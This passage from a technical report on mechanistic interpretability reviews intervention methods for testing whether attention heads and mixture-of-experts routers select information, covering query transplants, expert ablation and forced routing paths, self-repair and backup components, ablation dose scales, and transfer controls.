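where the head's weights determine wᵢⱼ, the strength of the interaction between the two features, and the remainder covers bias terms and whatever the features fail to capture. Suppose a feature for "an answer is needed" has strength 2, a feature for "correct answer" has strength 3, and their interaction is 0.5. The pair then contributes 3 to the score.

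This calculation shows how the score arises, but a large contribution to the score doesn't necessarily affect attention. For example, adding 3 to every token's score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how tokens compete for attention. Franco and colleagues' method handles this better because it measures how removing a signal changes the attention weight.

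Kamath and colleagues then tested the features by intervention. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", in selected heads only. This disruption should stop the model from repeating the name. The values stayed the same, so the name could still be copied, but the model offered generic names for aunts instead.

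In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. The experimenters suppressed a "yellow" feature and inserted a "red" one in these heads' queries, without changing the prompt. This attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

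That test is close to a transplant, except that the experimenters constructed the signal from features rather than copying it from another run. It predicts which heads should attend more and which less. Its prediction about the answer is easier to meet, because a yes-or-no question has only one other answer. The post presents these as case studies and gives no success rate over many prompts.

### Why a transplant is harder to pass by accident

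Disrupting a component that controls selection should make selection fail, but so should disrupting almost anything else that the task needs. Even if matched controls show that a component is specific to the task, it may not be what selects the item.

A transplant should make the model select a particular item. Filter-head transplants still succeeded about 80% of the time with seven other items in the list. If the intervention had only made the model choose at random, the model would have selected the predicted item one time in eight. The predicted item also changes with the donor, so a fixed bias towards some item or position can't match the predictions over many pairs of prompts.

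This advantage depends on the choice of donor. If the donor's answer is also the predicted answer, the transplant may simply have moved the answer. The predicted item should therefore be absent from the donor prompt and differ from both prompts' original answers. It should also occupy a different position from the donor's answer, unless the hypothesis is that the signal carries a position, as in GPT-2 small. Sen Sharma and colleagues reduced the influence of position by averaging each query over versions of the donor prompt with the matching item in different places.

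### When attention moves but the answer doesn't

Moving the query of a single filter head often redirected that head's attention without changing the model's choice. The other filter heads still had their original queries, and backup mechanisms may also have counteracted the change. This result alone shows that the query steers the head's attention, but not that the head determines the model's choice.

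Kamath and colleagues had the same difficulty with "Aunt Sally", where they had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to alter the answer. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

Later layers can also weaken or outweigh what the redirected head supplies. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) confirmed that signals in GPT-2 small directly affect later heads' outputs, but found that subsequent processing sometimes noticeably influenced performance after the intervention. Merullo and colleagues removed 97.5% of the logit difference by exchanging the one-dimensional signals between nearly identical prompts. This brought the two names almost level on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

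If attention moves but the model's answer stays the same, the next step is to measure the redirected head's output. An unchanged output means the old and new tokens supplied the same information. If the output did change, the experimenter can redirect several similar heads together, or hold the remaining heads' attention fixed so that they can't compensate.

A transplanted signal can change the answer without passing through the later head. To check for this, the experimenter can repeat the transplant while holding that head's attention weights at their original values. If the answer still changes, the signal reaches the output by a route that doesn't depend on where the head attends.

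## Changing which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer selects which experts, or sub-networks, process each token, whereas an attention head selects among tokens. If removing a chosen expert ruins the answer, that expert matters for the token. The router's choice may still not matter, because an expert it left out might have done just as well.

The router in the earlier example gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and runs the top two with rescaled weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the four experts would output 10, 2, 4 and 8 for the current token.

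| Intervention | Experts used (weights) | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (0.73) and 2 (0.27) | 7.85 |
| Set expert 1's output to zero | 1 (0.73, empty) and 2 (0.27) | 0.54 |
| Give both chosen experts equal weight | 1 (0.50) and 2 (0.50) | 6.00 |
| Block expert 1 before the router chooses | 2 (0.73) and 3 (0.27) | 2.54 |
| Add 8 to expert 4's score | 4 (0.99) and 1 (0.01) | 8.01 |
| Use another token's scores (−1, 0, 1, 2) | 4 (0.73) and 3 (0.27) | 6.92 |

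Zeroing expert 1 removes almost the whole output, so the expert matters. Replacing expert 1 with expert 4 hardly changes the output, so the choice between them doesn't matter here. Blocking expert 1 makes the router use the next-ranked expert instead, so the result depends on how good that replacement is.

Rescaling complicates these tests. Adding 8 to expert 4's score also cut expert 1's weight from 0.73 to 0.01. Some models skip the rescaling and use the original softmax weights, which here are 0.64 and 0.24. In those models, forcing in expert 4 raises the total weight from 0.88 to almost 1, so the layer's contribution can grow as well as change. These interventions also leave shared experts running, which may supply what a removed expert would have added.

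*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) replaces one active expert with an inactive one at up to three chosen layers, and the model recomputes the weights by its own rule. The experimenters also hold the experts fixed at any of the three layers they don't edit, so a swap at one layer can't change the routing at another.

### Which experts matter

Engineers who shrink these models delete the experts that seem least important, often judging by statistics recorded during normal use. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four such statistics: how often the router picks an expert, the expert's average routing weight when picked, the average size of its activations, and how much they vary. They used OLMoE (8 of 64 experts per token), Qwen1.5-MoE (4 of 60, plus a shared expert) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64, plus two shared experts).

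The researchers ranked the active experts at each of 200 token positions by one statistic. They set the top-ranked expert's output to zero and measured the rise in negative log-likelihood (NLL), then did the same with the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic predicts importance, removing the top-ranked expert should raise NLL more.

Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics at five layers in three models, for a total of 60 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of these would succeed by chance even if every statistic were useless, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests per model, a result needed p < 0.0025, and the rank-based Wilcoxon test had to agree. All four statistics failed at every layer of every model.

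As a check on the method, they ranked the experts by the router's weight for each token. This predicted importance at one layer, the last in OLMoE, where the average difference was 0.231 standard deviations. Variation in activations, one of the statistics that failed, had a similar effect at Qwen's last layer. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 0.36, which puts the estimate near 0.22, and it failed only the rank test. The recorded statistics are poor guides to importance, but they may carry some information.

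A second experiment suggests why no ranking could do well. Engmann and colleagues zeroed up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts, starting with the highest weights. At the layers they tested in the first ten, zeroing all seven raised the NLL by less than 0.083 nats on average. At the last layer, zeroing two raised it by 0.155 nats and zeroing seven raised it by 0.431. If a layer can lose nearly all its active experts without much harm, it makes little difference which one is removed first. OLMoE has no shared experts, so the remaining expert, the later layers or the residual stream must have made up for the loss.

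Blocking a group of experts can affect a model even where blocking a single expert doesn't. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model that uses 8 of 128 experts per layer and one shared expert. Before blocking any experts, they identified six groups of 16 that the router favoured, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general questions. They counted a group as specialised if blocking it harmed performance on its own kind of text more than blocking 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed performance on any related kind.

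Only the Arabic group passed a strict statistical test on new texts. Blocking it raised the NLL on Arabic by 1.80 nats, against an upper limit of 0.64 for random groups, and the largest increase on another language was 0.43. Blocking the Spanish group raised the NLL by 1.29 nats on Spanish and by 0.43 on Arabic, almost exactly a third as much. The mathematics group looked specialised when Salomone and colleagues measured the likelihood of correct solutions, but blocking it also hurt general reasoning when they measured accuracy.

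The router could replace the blocked experts with others, so these losses measure how much worse the replacements were. Salomone and colleagues also seem to have blocked the same expert numbers in every layer. This could have hidden groups of experts that specialise within a layer, because expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next.

### A single expert and the word "brain"

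The clearest damage from changing a single expert appears in much smaller models. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with 76–84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each tiny expert reads one direction in the token's vector and writes along one direction. The router gives every expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and picks those closest to the token's position.

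For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", they zeroed the highest-weighted expert in one layer at a time. Zeroing expert 420 in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Of these interventions, it had the largest effect, with a KL divergence of 0.468.

They also blocked an expert associated with time, which lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% on suitable prompts. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control because the router uses so few of the 1,024 experts for any token that a random one was probably already inactive. A fairer control would block another expert that was active on the same token.

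Ternovtsii and Bilak got cleaner evidence by replacing the output vector of an expert for place names while leaving the router unchanged. The probability of geographic words fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and stayed the same on control prompts. Like replacing an attention head's value while keeping its weight, this shows that the expert's output matters, but it doesn't test whether the router had to pick that expert.

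### Why the routing layout can matter so little

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) also compared routing layouts. In some of their models, a token passes through one round of experts per layer, while in others it passes through three and the router chooses again for each round. Over 15 training runs, five layouts reached perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72, which Ternovtsii and Bilak treat as equivalent.

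This is compatible with the "brain" result because the two experiments disturb different things. The layout comparison trains a new network for each design, so the experts can adapt to whatever tokens they receive. The knockout disturbs a network that has already been trained, and its later layers were trained with a particular expert in place.

Two further designs cast doubt on how much the router's choice matters. Perplexity was 35.03 with expert positions fixed at random, and 36.04 with a rule that assigned experts by a token's place in the text, regardless of the token. The second figure is only 0.06 nats worse than the best of the five layouts, though it comes from a single run. Deleting an expert from that second network would presumably still hurt performance on the tokens assigned to it, even though the rule ignored their content.

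However, routing does affect quality. A standard router with 5.3 times as many routing parameters reached 32.76. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that routers and experts also adapt to each other. Its training method replaced only about 0.57 of the eight experts chosen per token, and swapping routers between finished models showed that the best results needed a router and experts trained together.

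The "brain" result is harder to reconcile with OLMoE, where removing seven of eight experts in an early layer had little effect on the loss. The results differ partly because Engmann and colleagues averaged the loss over many ordinary tokens, while the "brain" figure is one word's probability on one prompt. But the first layer was also the most sensitive on average in the small model and among the least sensitive in OLMoE. The experts' size and training may explain this difference, but neither experiment varied them.

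### Would other experts have done better?

Testing the router's choice directly requires running the alternatives. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128 experts per layer. They took the model's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they drew 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the 32 experts the router scored highest, recomputed the routing weights, and measured the probability of the token that came next in the solution. The table shows results for the last layer, with tokens grouped by their average probability under the alternatives.

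| Average under alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's own set | Best of the 33 sets | Router's set was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

For nearly four-fifths of tokens, choosing between these sets of experts made almost no difference. For the hardest 7%, another set could raise the probability of the right token by 20.4 percentage points. In three other models, the possible increase for such tokens was 11.8 to 24.9 points.

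Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on difficult tokens. The 20-point gap exaggerates the problem because the experimenters picked the best set after seeing the answer, and with 32 attempts, some set will usually beat even a sensible choice. The router's rank is a fairer measure. Its set ranked in the top ten for 36.7% of the hardest tokens, compared with 30.3% expected by chance, so it was about average among the alternatives. But all the alternatives came from experts that the router already scored highly. The router may be good at excluding the other 96 experts, which the experimenters never tried.

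Standard training could produce this pattern, because it measures the loss only for the experts that ran, not the loss the others would have produced. When Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, the model's success rate on competition problems changed. At least some of the difficulty therefore comes from which experts the router chooses rather than from what the experts can do.

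### Forcing tokens onto a path

A token's path is the sequence of experts it is routed through across the layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) reports that tokens with the same path through the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B often share a meaning, even across languages. For example, "cholesterol" and "sugar" shared a path with Chinese and Spanish words for related substances. This is a correlation. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) tested whether the path also affects the output.

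They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a path for religion, they ran words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and noted which expert most often scored highest at each layer. They then added 8 to that expert's score at every chosen layer while the model generated text. The router still picked the other seven experts. As a control, they boosted a random expert in each layer by the same amount. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes a gentler boost, scaled to the spread of the scores, so the router can still leave the expert out if its score is low enough.

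Forcing a model to use the path for a different format changed the text it produced. A colon in Python code normally comes before a data type, and a colon in a clock time comes before digits. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the code colon and the text after it onto the clock-time path, the share of digits in the output rose from 8.7% to 79.2%. Using a random path instead lowered the share to 1.8%.

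Paths for topics changed word probabilities but hardly changed the generated text. A religion path built from Chinese words raised the probability of English religion words to 7.1 times its level under a random path, though that probability stayed under 1%. The two sets of words share no tokens, so the model wasn't repeating the words that defined the path. A money path made money words more probable, but they still made up about 1% of the generated text, no more than with a random path. Of nine topics, religion and money had strong effects, law had a weak one, and the other six had no reliable effect.

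The difference may come from how the model's own output affects what it writes next. Forcing the path for only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 21%, and forcing it for the first four raised it to 60%. A digit makes further digits likely, so forcing the path briefly is enough to start a run of them. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that topic words don't reinforce themselves in this way, but they don't test that directly.

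A boost of 8 also gives the forced expert a weight of about 0.96, whereas a top expert in this model normally gets about 0.42. To separate the expert's identity from its weight, Athmaram and colleagues set the weight themselves before rescaling. At a weight of 0.42, the religion experts raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times normal, although the effect wasn't significant on a second list of words. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts didn't raise the probability at any weight. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which expert runs, and its size on that expert's weight.

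A change in the experts' total weight can hide a path's effect, as happened in OLMoE. This model doesn't rescale the weights of its chosen experts, so the boost raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the clock-time path had no effect on the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues restored the usual total, the share rose from 4% to 28%, though only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion path had no effect, perhaps because the model's shared experts kept supplying the usual output.

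These experiments show that a path can be sufficient to change the output, but not that the model normally depends on it. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally chosen expert from the path, the drop was no larger, within the test's error, than when they removed a matched expert outside it. They didn't try removing the whole path.

### Changing the routers in every layer

In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) had nine models judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. They used 290 pairs, each containing a correct and an erroneous version of a solution up to that step. They recorded a model's router scores on one version and inserted them while the model judged the other. The text being judged stayed the same, and the model applied its usual rules to the inserted scores to choose and weight its experts.

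They measured how strongly the model preferred the word "incorrect" to "correct". This preference is normally stronger for the erroneous step. If the judgement follows the routing, the swap should shrink or reverse that gap. Replacing the scores in one layer left 97–102% of the gap, while replacing them in every layer, for every token in the step, left 33–66%. As with attention knockouts, testing only one layer at a time would have suggested that the controller has almost no effect on the judgement.

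Du and colleagues compared this with replacing the residual stream after one layer. In the table, a negative figure means the gap reversed. The last two columns show how much more the model favoured "incorrect" when the inserted activations came from a wrong step rather than a correct one.

| Model | Gap left: all routers | Gap left: residual stream | Follows correctness: all routers | Follows correctness: residual stream |
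|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33% | −80% | −0.08 (unclear) | 0.66 |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 49% | 50% | 0.01 (unclear) | 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54% | −81% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37% | 53% | −0.01 (unclear) | 0.20 |

At a single layer, replacing the residual stream always had a larger effect than replacing the router scores. Replacing the scores in all routers still had a smaller effect than replacing the residual stream in six of the nine models, with no clear difference in two and a larger effect in GPT-OSS-120B. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so replacing it changes far more than the routing. Its larger effect therefore doesn't show that routing is unimportant.

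A smaller gap also doesn't show that the swap transferred the other step's correctness. Suppose the preference for "incorrect" is −2 on the correct step and +2 on the erroneous one. If the swap merely disrupts the model, both could move to 0, closing the gap. Random changes of the same size had a smaller effect than the real scores in all nine models, though only barely in OLMoE. But scores from a different problem had a larger effect than those from the paired solution in eight of the nine.

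Du and colleagues therefore kept the judged step fixed and replaced its router scores with those of a donor step from another problem, first a correct step and then an erroneous one. Whether the donor step was correct made no detectable difference in any model when they replaced one layer's scores, and a clear difference only in GPT-OSS-20B when they replaced all layers' scores. The same comparison on the residual stream gave a clear difference in eight of nine models, even though it replaced only the last token's vector at one layer. The measure can therefore detect an effect of the donor step's correctness.

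Du and colleagues could use the router scores at one layer to rank an erroneous step above a correct one 80–88% of the time in the eight models they probed. The routing thus reflected whether a step was correct, and it affected the judgement, but in most models there was no sign that the information about correctness was what affected the judgement. Similarly, the g in network C follows the cue and changes the answer without selecting anything.

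### Specialised experts or selection by content

An expert is specialised if removing it harms one kind of output much more than others, and more than removing an equally active expert does. The Arabic group comes close to this standard. Selection by content is a stronger claim because it requires the router to choose experts based on the token's content, and the output to depend on that match. A network that assigned experts by position could have important experts and still fail this test.

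The first half of the claim concerns what determines the router's choices. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) separates two causes of a changed route, the activations and the router, by feeding a source model's activations to a merged model's router and vice versa. The same idea works within one model. If the experimenter keeps the router fixed and changes only the content of its input, any change in the chosen experts must come from that content.

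The clock-time path is the best evidence so far for the second half, because experts favoured by one kind of colon produced the predicted output on another kind, while random experts did not. The evidence would be stronger if the test used natural weights and if disrupting the whole path were shown to stop the model from writing times.

Even then, the experiment would show that the router selects a computation rather than information, which is the kind of selection this report is about. Every expert reads the token's whole vector, and *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a standard layer all the chosen experts also write to the same coordinates. Using different experts therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses different information. To test whether it does, one could describe an object as red and round, ask for its colour, and replay the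 router scores recorded when the question was about its shape. If the routers select between colour and shape, changing "red" to "blue" should now affect the answer less, and changing "round" to "square" should affect it more. If both changes affect the answer less, the new experts have damaged the answer without selecting anything.

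## Why a test can give the wrong answer

When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in an early layer of OLMoE, the model's loss hardly rose. The experts may have been doing very little, or later layers may have made up for them. A test gives a false negative if other components compensate for a missing controller. It gives a false positive if the disturbance itself upsets later stages, so that behaviour suffers even though the disturbed component doesn't control it. Even when a component does matter, a researcher can be wrong about what it does.

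### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured compensation, or *self-repair*, in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. On 1,209 factual prompts, it compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, measured by replacing the layer's output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also removes information that later layers might need.

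In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and had been one earlier explanation.

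Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

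Part of this repair comes from the model's final normalisation and doesn't require any other head or feed-forward layer to respond. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division makes everything that remains slightly larger. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The logit is then 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

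### Backups and counterweights

A later component N can compensate for a missing component P in two ways. N may be a backup that starts working when P is gone, or a counterweight that always cancels part of what P adds and so has less to cancel when P is gone. The table shows the answer's score in an invented example where P adds 1.

| | Normal run | P removed, N responds | P removed, N frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
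| N is a backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| N is a counterweight | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 |

Whether N is a backup or a counterweight, removing P lowers the score by 0.3, and removing P with N frozen at its normal output lowers it by 1, which is P's direct effect. The smaller drop is misleading only if N is a backup. If N is a counterweight, P was raising the score by only 0.3 overall.

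In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair comes from counterweights, components that oppose a signal roughly in proportion to its strength. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal value (+1) through a neutral value (0) to its value for the opposite statement (−1). The contribution of a component that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat and then jump. But the contributions of 68 of the 81 later neurons and other directions they examined changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these moved against it. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at two others with a median error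 of 9% of each direction's range.

A straight line rules out a sudden switch, but a backup could also respond gradually by adding 0.7 × (1 − P), which would give the same slope as the counterweight. The two differ in the undisturbed run, where the backup adds nothing and the counterweight subtracts. The clearest examples from Ahmad and colleagues opposed the verdict in the undisturbed run, as a counterweight would. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict's margin by 2.1 in that run and raised it by as much as 3.9 after they reversed the signal. All of this evidence for larger models comes from one true-or-false task.

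In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar opposition without removing anything. In five of seven model families, each layer's output pointed partly against the output of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's output also changed how strongly the next layer opposed it. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, but its heads still compensate for one another, so opposition between neighbouring layers can't explain every case of self-repair.

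### Removing components together

An experimenter can expose a backup only by removing it together with the component it replaces. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name-mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight known backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

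Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This shows that the backups had been compensating for the removal by changing their outputs. Freezing *all* later components would measure the name movers' immediate effect, without any compensation.

Gong and colleagues looked for backups without knowing them in advance by measuring the effect of removing each remaining head, with and without the name movers. They ranked the heads by how much this effect grew when the name movers were missing. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for damage, change in output and depth, the figure fell to 40%, no better than chance. The ranking therefore depended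 on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage. The method was less precise for other mechanisms. It agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Disturbing heads more gently doesn't avoid the problem of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in Pythia-410M after rounding the weights of selected heads to 4 bits, which leaves the heads running but less accurate. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 of which came from the response of other heads and feed-forward layers.

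Brains can also compensate for disruption, as in a mouse experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Each hemisphere has a motor-planning area whose activity indicates which movement the mouse is about to make. When the experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, its disrupted activity quickly returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The one-sided test alone could have suggested that the plan was stored somewhere else entirely, but silencing both sides showed that each could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

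*Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports similar compensation for eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that permanently removing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs rapid eye movements only temporarily, while removing both impairs them persistently. Bollimunta and colleagues, however, describe the impairment from damage to the colliculus alone as lasting.

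### When the disturbance does the damage

Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment on zebra finches by Otchy and colleagues (2015). Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted singing immediately, but permanently destroying the region disrupted it only temporarily. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing upsets the circuits that normally receive the region's signals. The song can therefore fail even if the silenced region doesn't produce it.

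Recovery after permanent damage to a brain region is also ambiguous. The region may have been unnecessary, or the rest of the brain may have learned to take over its function. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, experimenters permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in a song area of songbirds' brains. The birds' song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to its original form, although some of the neural activity remained abnormal.

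A frozen network cannot adapt, so it behaves more like the suddenly silenced bird. For example, later layers in Fesser and colleagues' vision models needed the broadcast sinks' usual vector but little information from the sinks about the current image. An experimenter who only zeroed the sinks might have concluded that they carried important information about each image.

Ahmad and colleagues put the common replacement values on one scale to show how they differ. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, the dose is

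λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the neuron's two normal values, and Δ is its value on the opposite prompt minus its value on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 swaps them. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
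|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Mean of a balanced dataset | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of a dataset with more true statements | 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from a false statement | 3 | −1 | +1 |

Zeroing this neuron changes its signal instead of removing it. On the true statement, zeroing makes the neuron indicate "false" four times as strongly as a false statement would, and on the false statement it strengthens the correct signal. The dose also depends on the pair. If the two values were 4.1 and 3.9, zeroing would give doses of −40 and +40. The balanced mean works well in this example, but it can be far from neutral for pairs whose midpoint differs from that mean.

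Rushing and Nanda compared zero, mean and resample ablation on a head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head helped most. Normalisation scaled up the rest of the residual stream on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been adding to it. That head was in the last attention layer of a model whose attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel, so no later component could have responded, and normalisation must have caused the rise.

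Some researchers recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the increase in other heads largely disappeared. The normalisation had therefore added noise to the search for backups but had not created them.

The matched control proposed for the replay test also helps expose false positives. It replays a controller's output from another prompt with the same cue. If this does as much damage as replaying an output from a prompt with the opposite cue, the damage can't be evidence of selection.

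### Changing the corruption or the measure

In activation patching, the corrupted prompt determines what the test can detect. Zhang and Nanda's example replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. A component that indicates "the answer is a European city" would have nearly the same value for both landmarks, so patching it would have little effect. If the corrupted prompt named the Taj Mahal, patching the same component could have a large effect. Corrupting the prompt with random noise would also disturb the component, but could produce activations unlike any the later layers received during training.

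The choice of measure can also affect the result. Suppose the right answer's logit in the corrupted run is 4 below that of the only alternative, so its probability is 1.8%. Patching in a head that favours the right answer might reduce the gap to 3 and raise the probability to 4.7%. Patching in a head that opposes the right answer equally strongly would widen the gap to 5 and lower the probability to 0.7%. Both heads change the logit difference by 1, but the first changes the probability by 2.9 percentage points and the second by only 1.1. This helps explain why Zhang and Nanda found only one of GPT-2's two opposing heads when they scored by probability.

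Hu and colleagues propose five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms. Their "Principle 0", which comes before these five, is that every conclusion depends on how the researcher made the measurement. For patching, this means repeating the test with a second corruption and a second measure. If a head matters only under one combination of corruption and measure, the result may still be real, but it needs a narrower description.

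### Heads that matter but don't carry the computation

A head may not select the operation even if removing it harms arithmetic, restoring its output repairs the harm, and a probe can decode from it whether the prompt asks for addition or subtraction. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether heads select the operation by moving their outputs from a prompt that asked for one operation to a prompt that asked for another.

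The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons, dates, times and properties of digits. About 8 of the 15 model-task combinations received the full transfer test. The table shows the heads that passed the three usual checks and contributed mainly while the model was reading the prompt. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the answer that the donor's operation would produce.

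| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired by restoring them | Effect of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1 | 82% | +1.209, but control +1.338 |
| Llama, digits | 1 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 1 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 1 (another head) | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 1 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | 5 | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 1 | 95% | Controls moved about as much |
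| Mistral, comparisons | 5 | 83% | Controls moved about as much |

In the test on Qwen's times, moving the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more probable. In the control, the donor prompt asked for the same computation as the target prompt, in a different form, and this raised the addition answer even more. The transfer had therefore moved something general about the prompt, and Quirke found that unrelated candidate answers also became more probable. Without the control, the result would look like a success.

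Another control checks whether the transfer moved an answer rather than an operation. Adding two hours to 3:00 and subtracting two hours from 7:00 are different operations that both give 5:00. If both donors raise the probability of 5:00 equally, the answer alone can explain the effect. Quirke used this *same-answer* control on a group of directions in another Qwen head, which carried information about choices such as the largest or smallest item. Injecting them raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222. Same-answer donors had a similar effect, and the model's preferred answer didn't change even on prompts chosen to be easy to flip.

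These failures don't prove that the models lack a transferable signal for choosing an operation. Quirke checked the method with a direction already known to carry a task. The direction raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% on prompts that didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. One of three small transformers trained on addition and subtraction developed a compact signal that could override the prompt's instruction. Injecting that signal raised success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The method can therefore work, but nobody has shown that it would detect such a signal in the attention heads of the larger models.

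The number of heads moved in a test may also matter. Sen Sharma and colleagues transferred a selection criterion by moving the queries of 79 heads, but moving the queries of just one head often failed. Quirke moved the outputs of at most five heads in the cases above, so other heads may have kept the original operation going. If so, the result is a false negative of the same kind that affects ablation.

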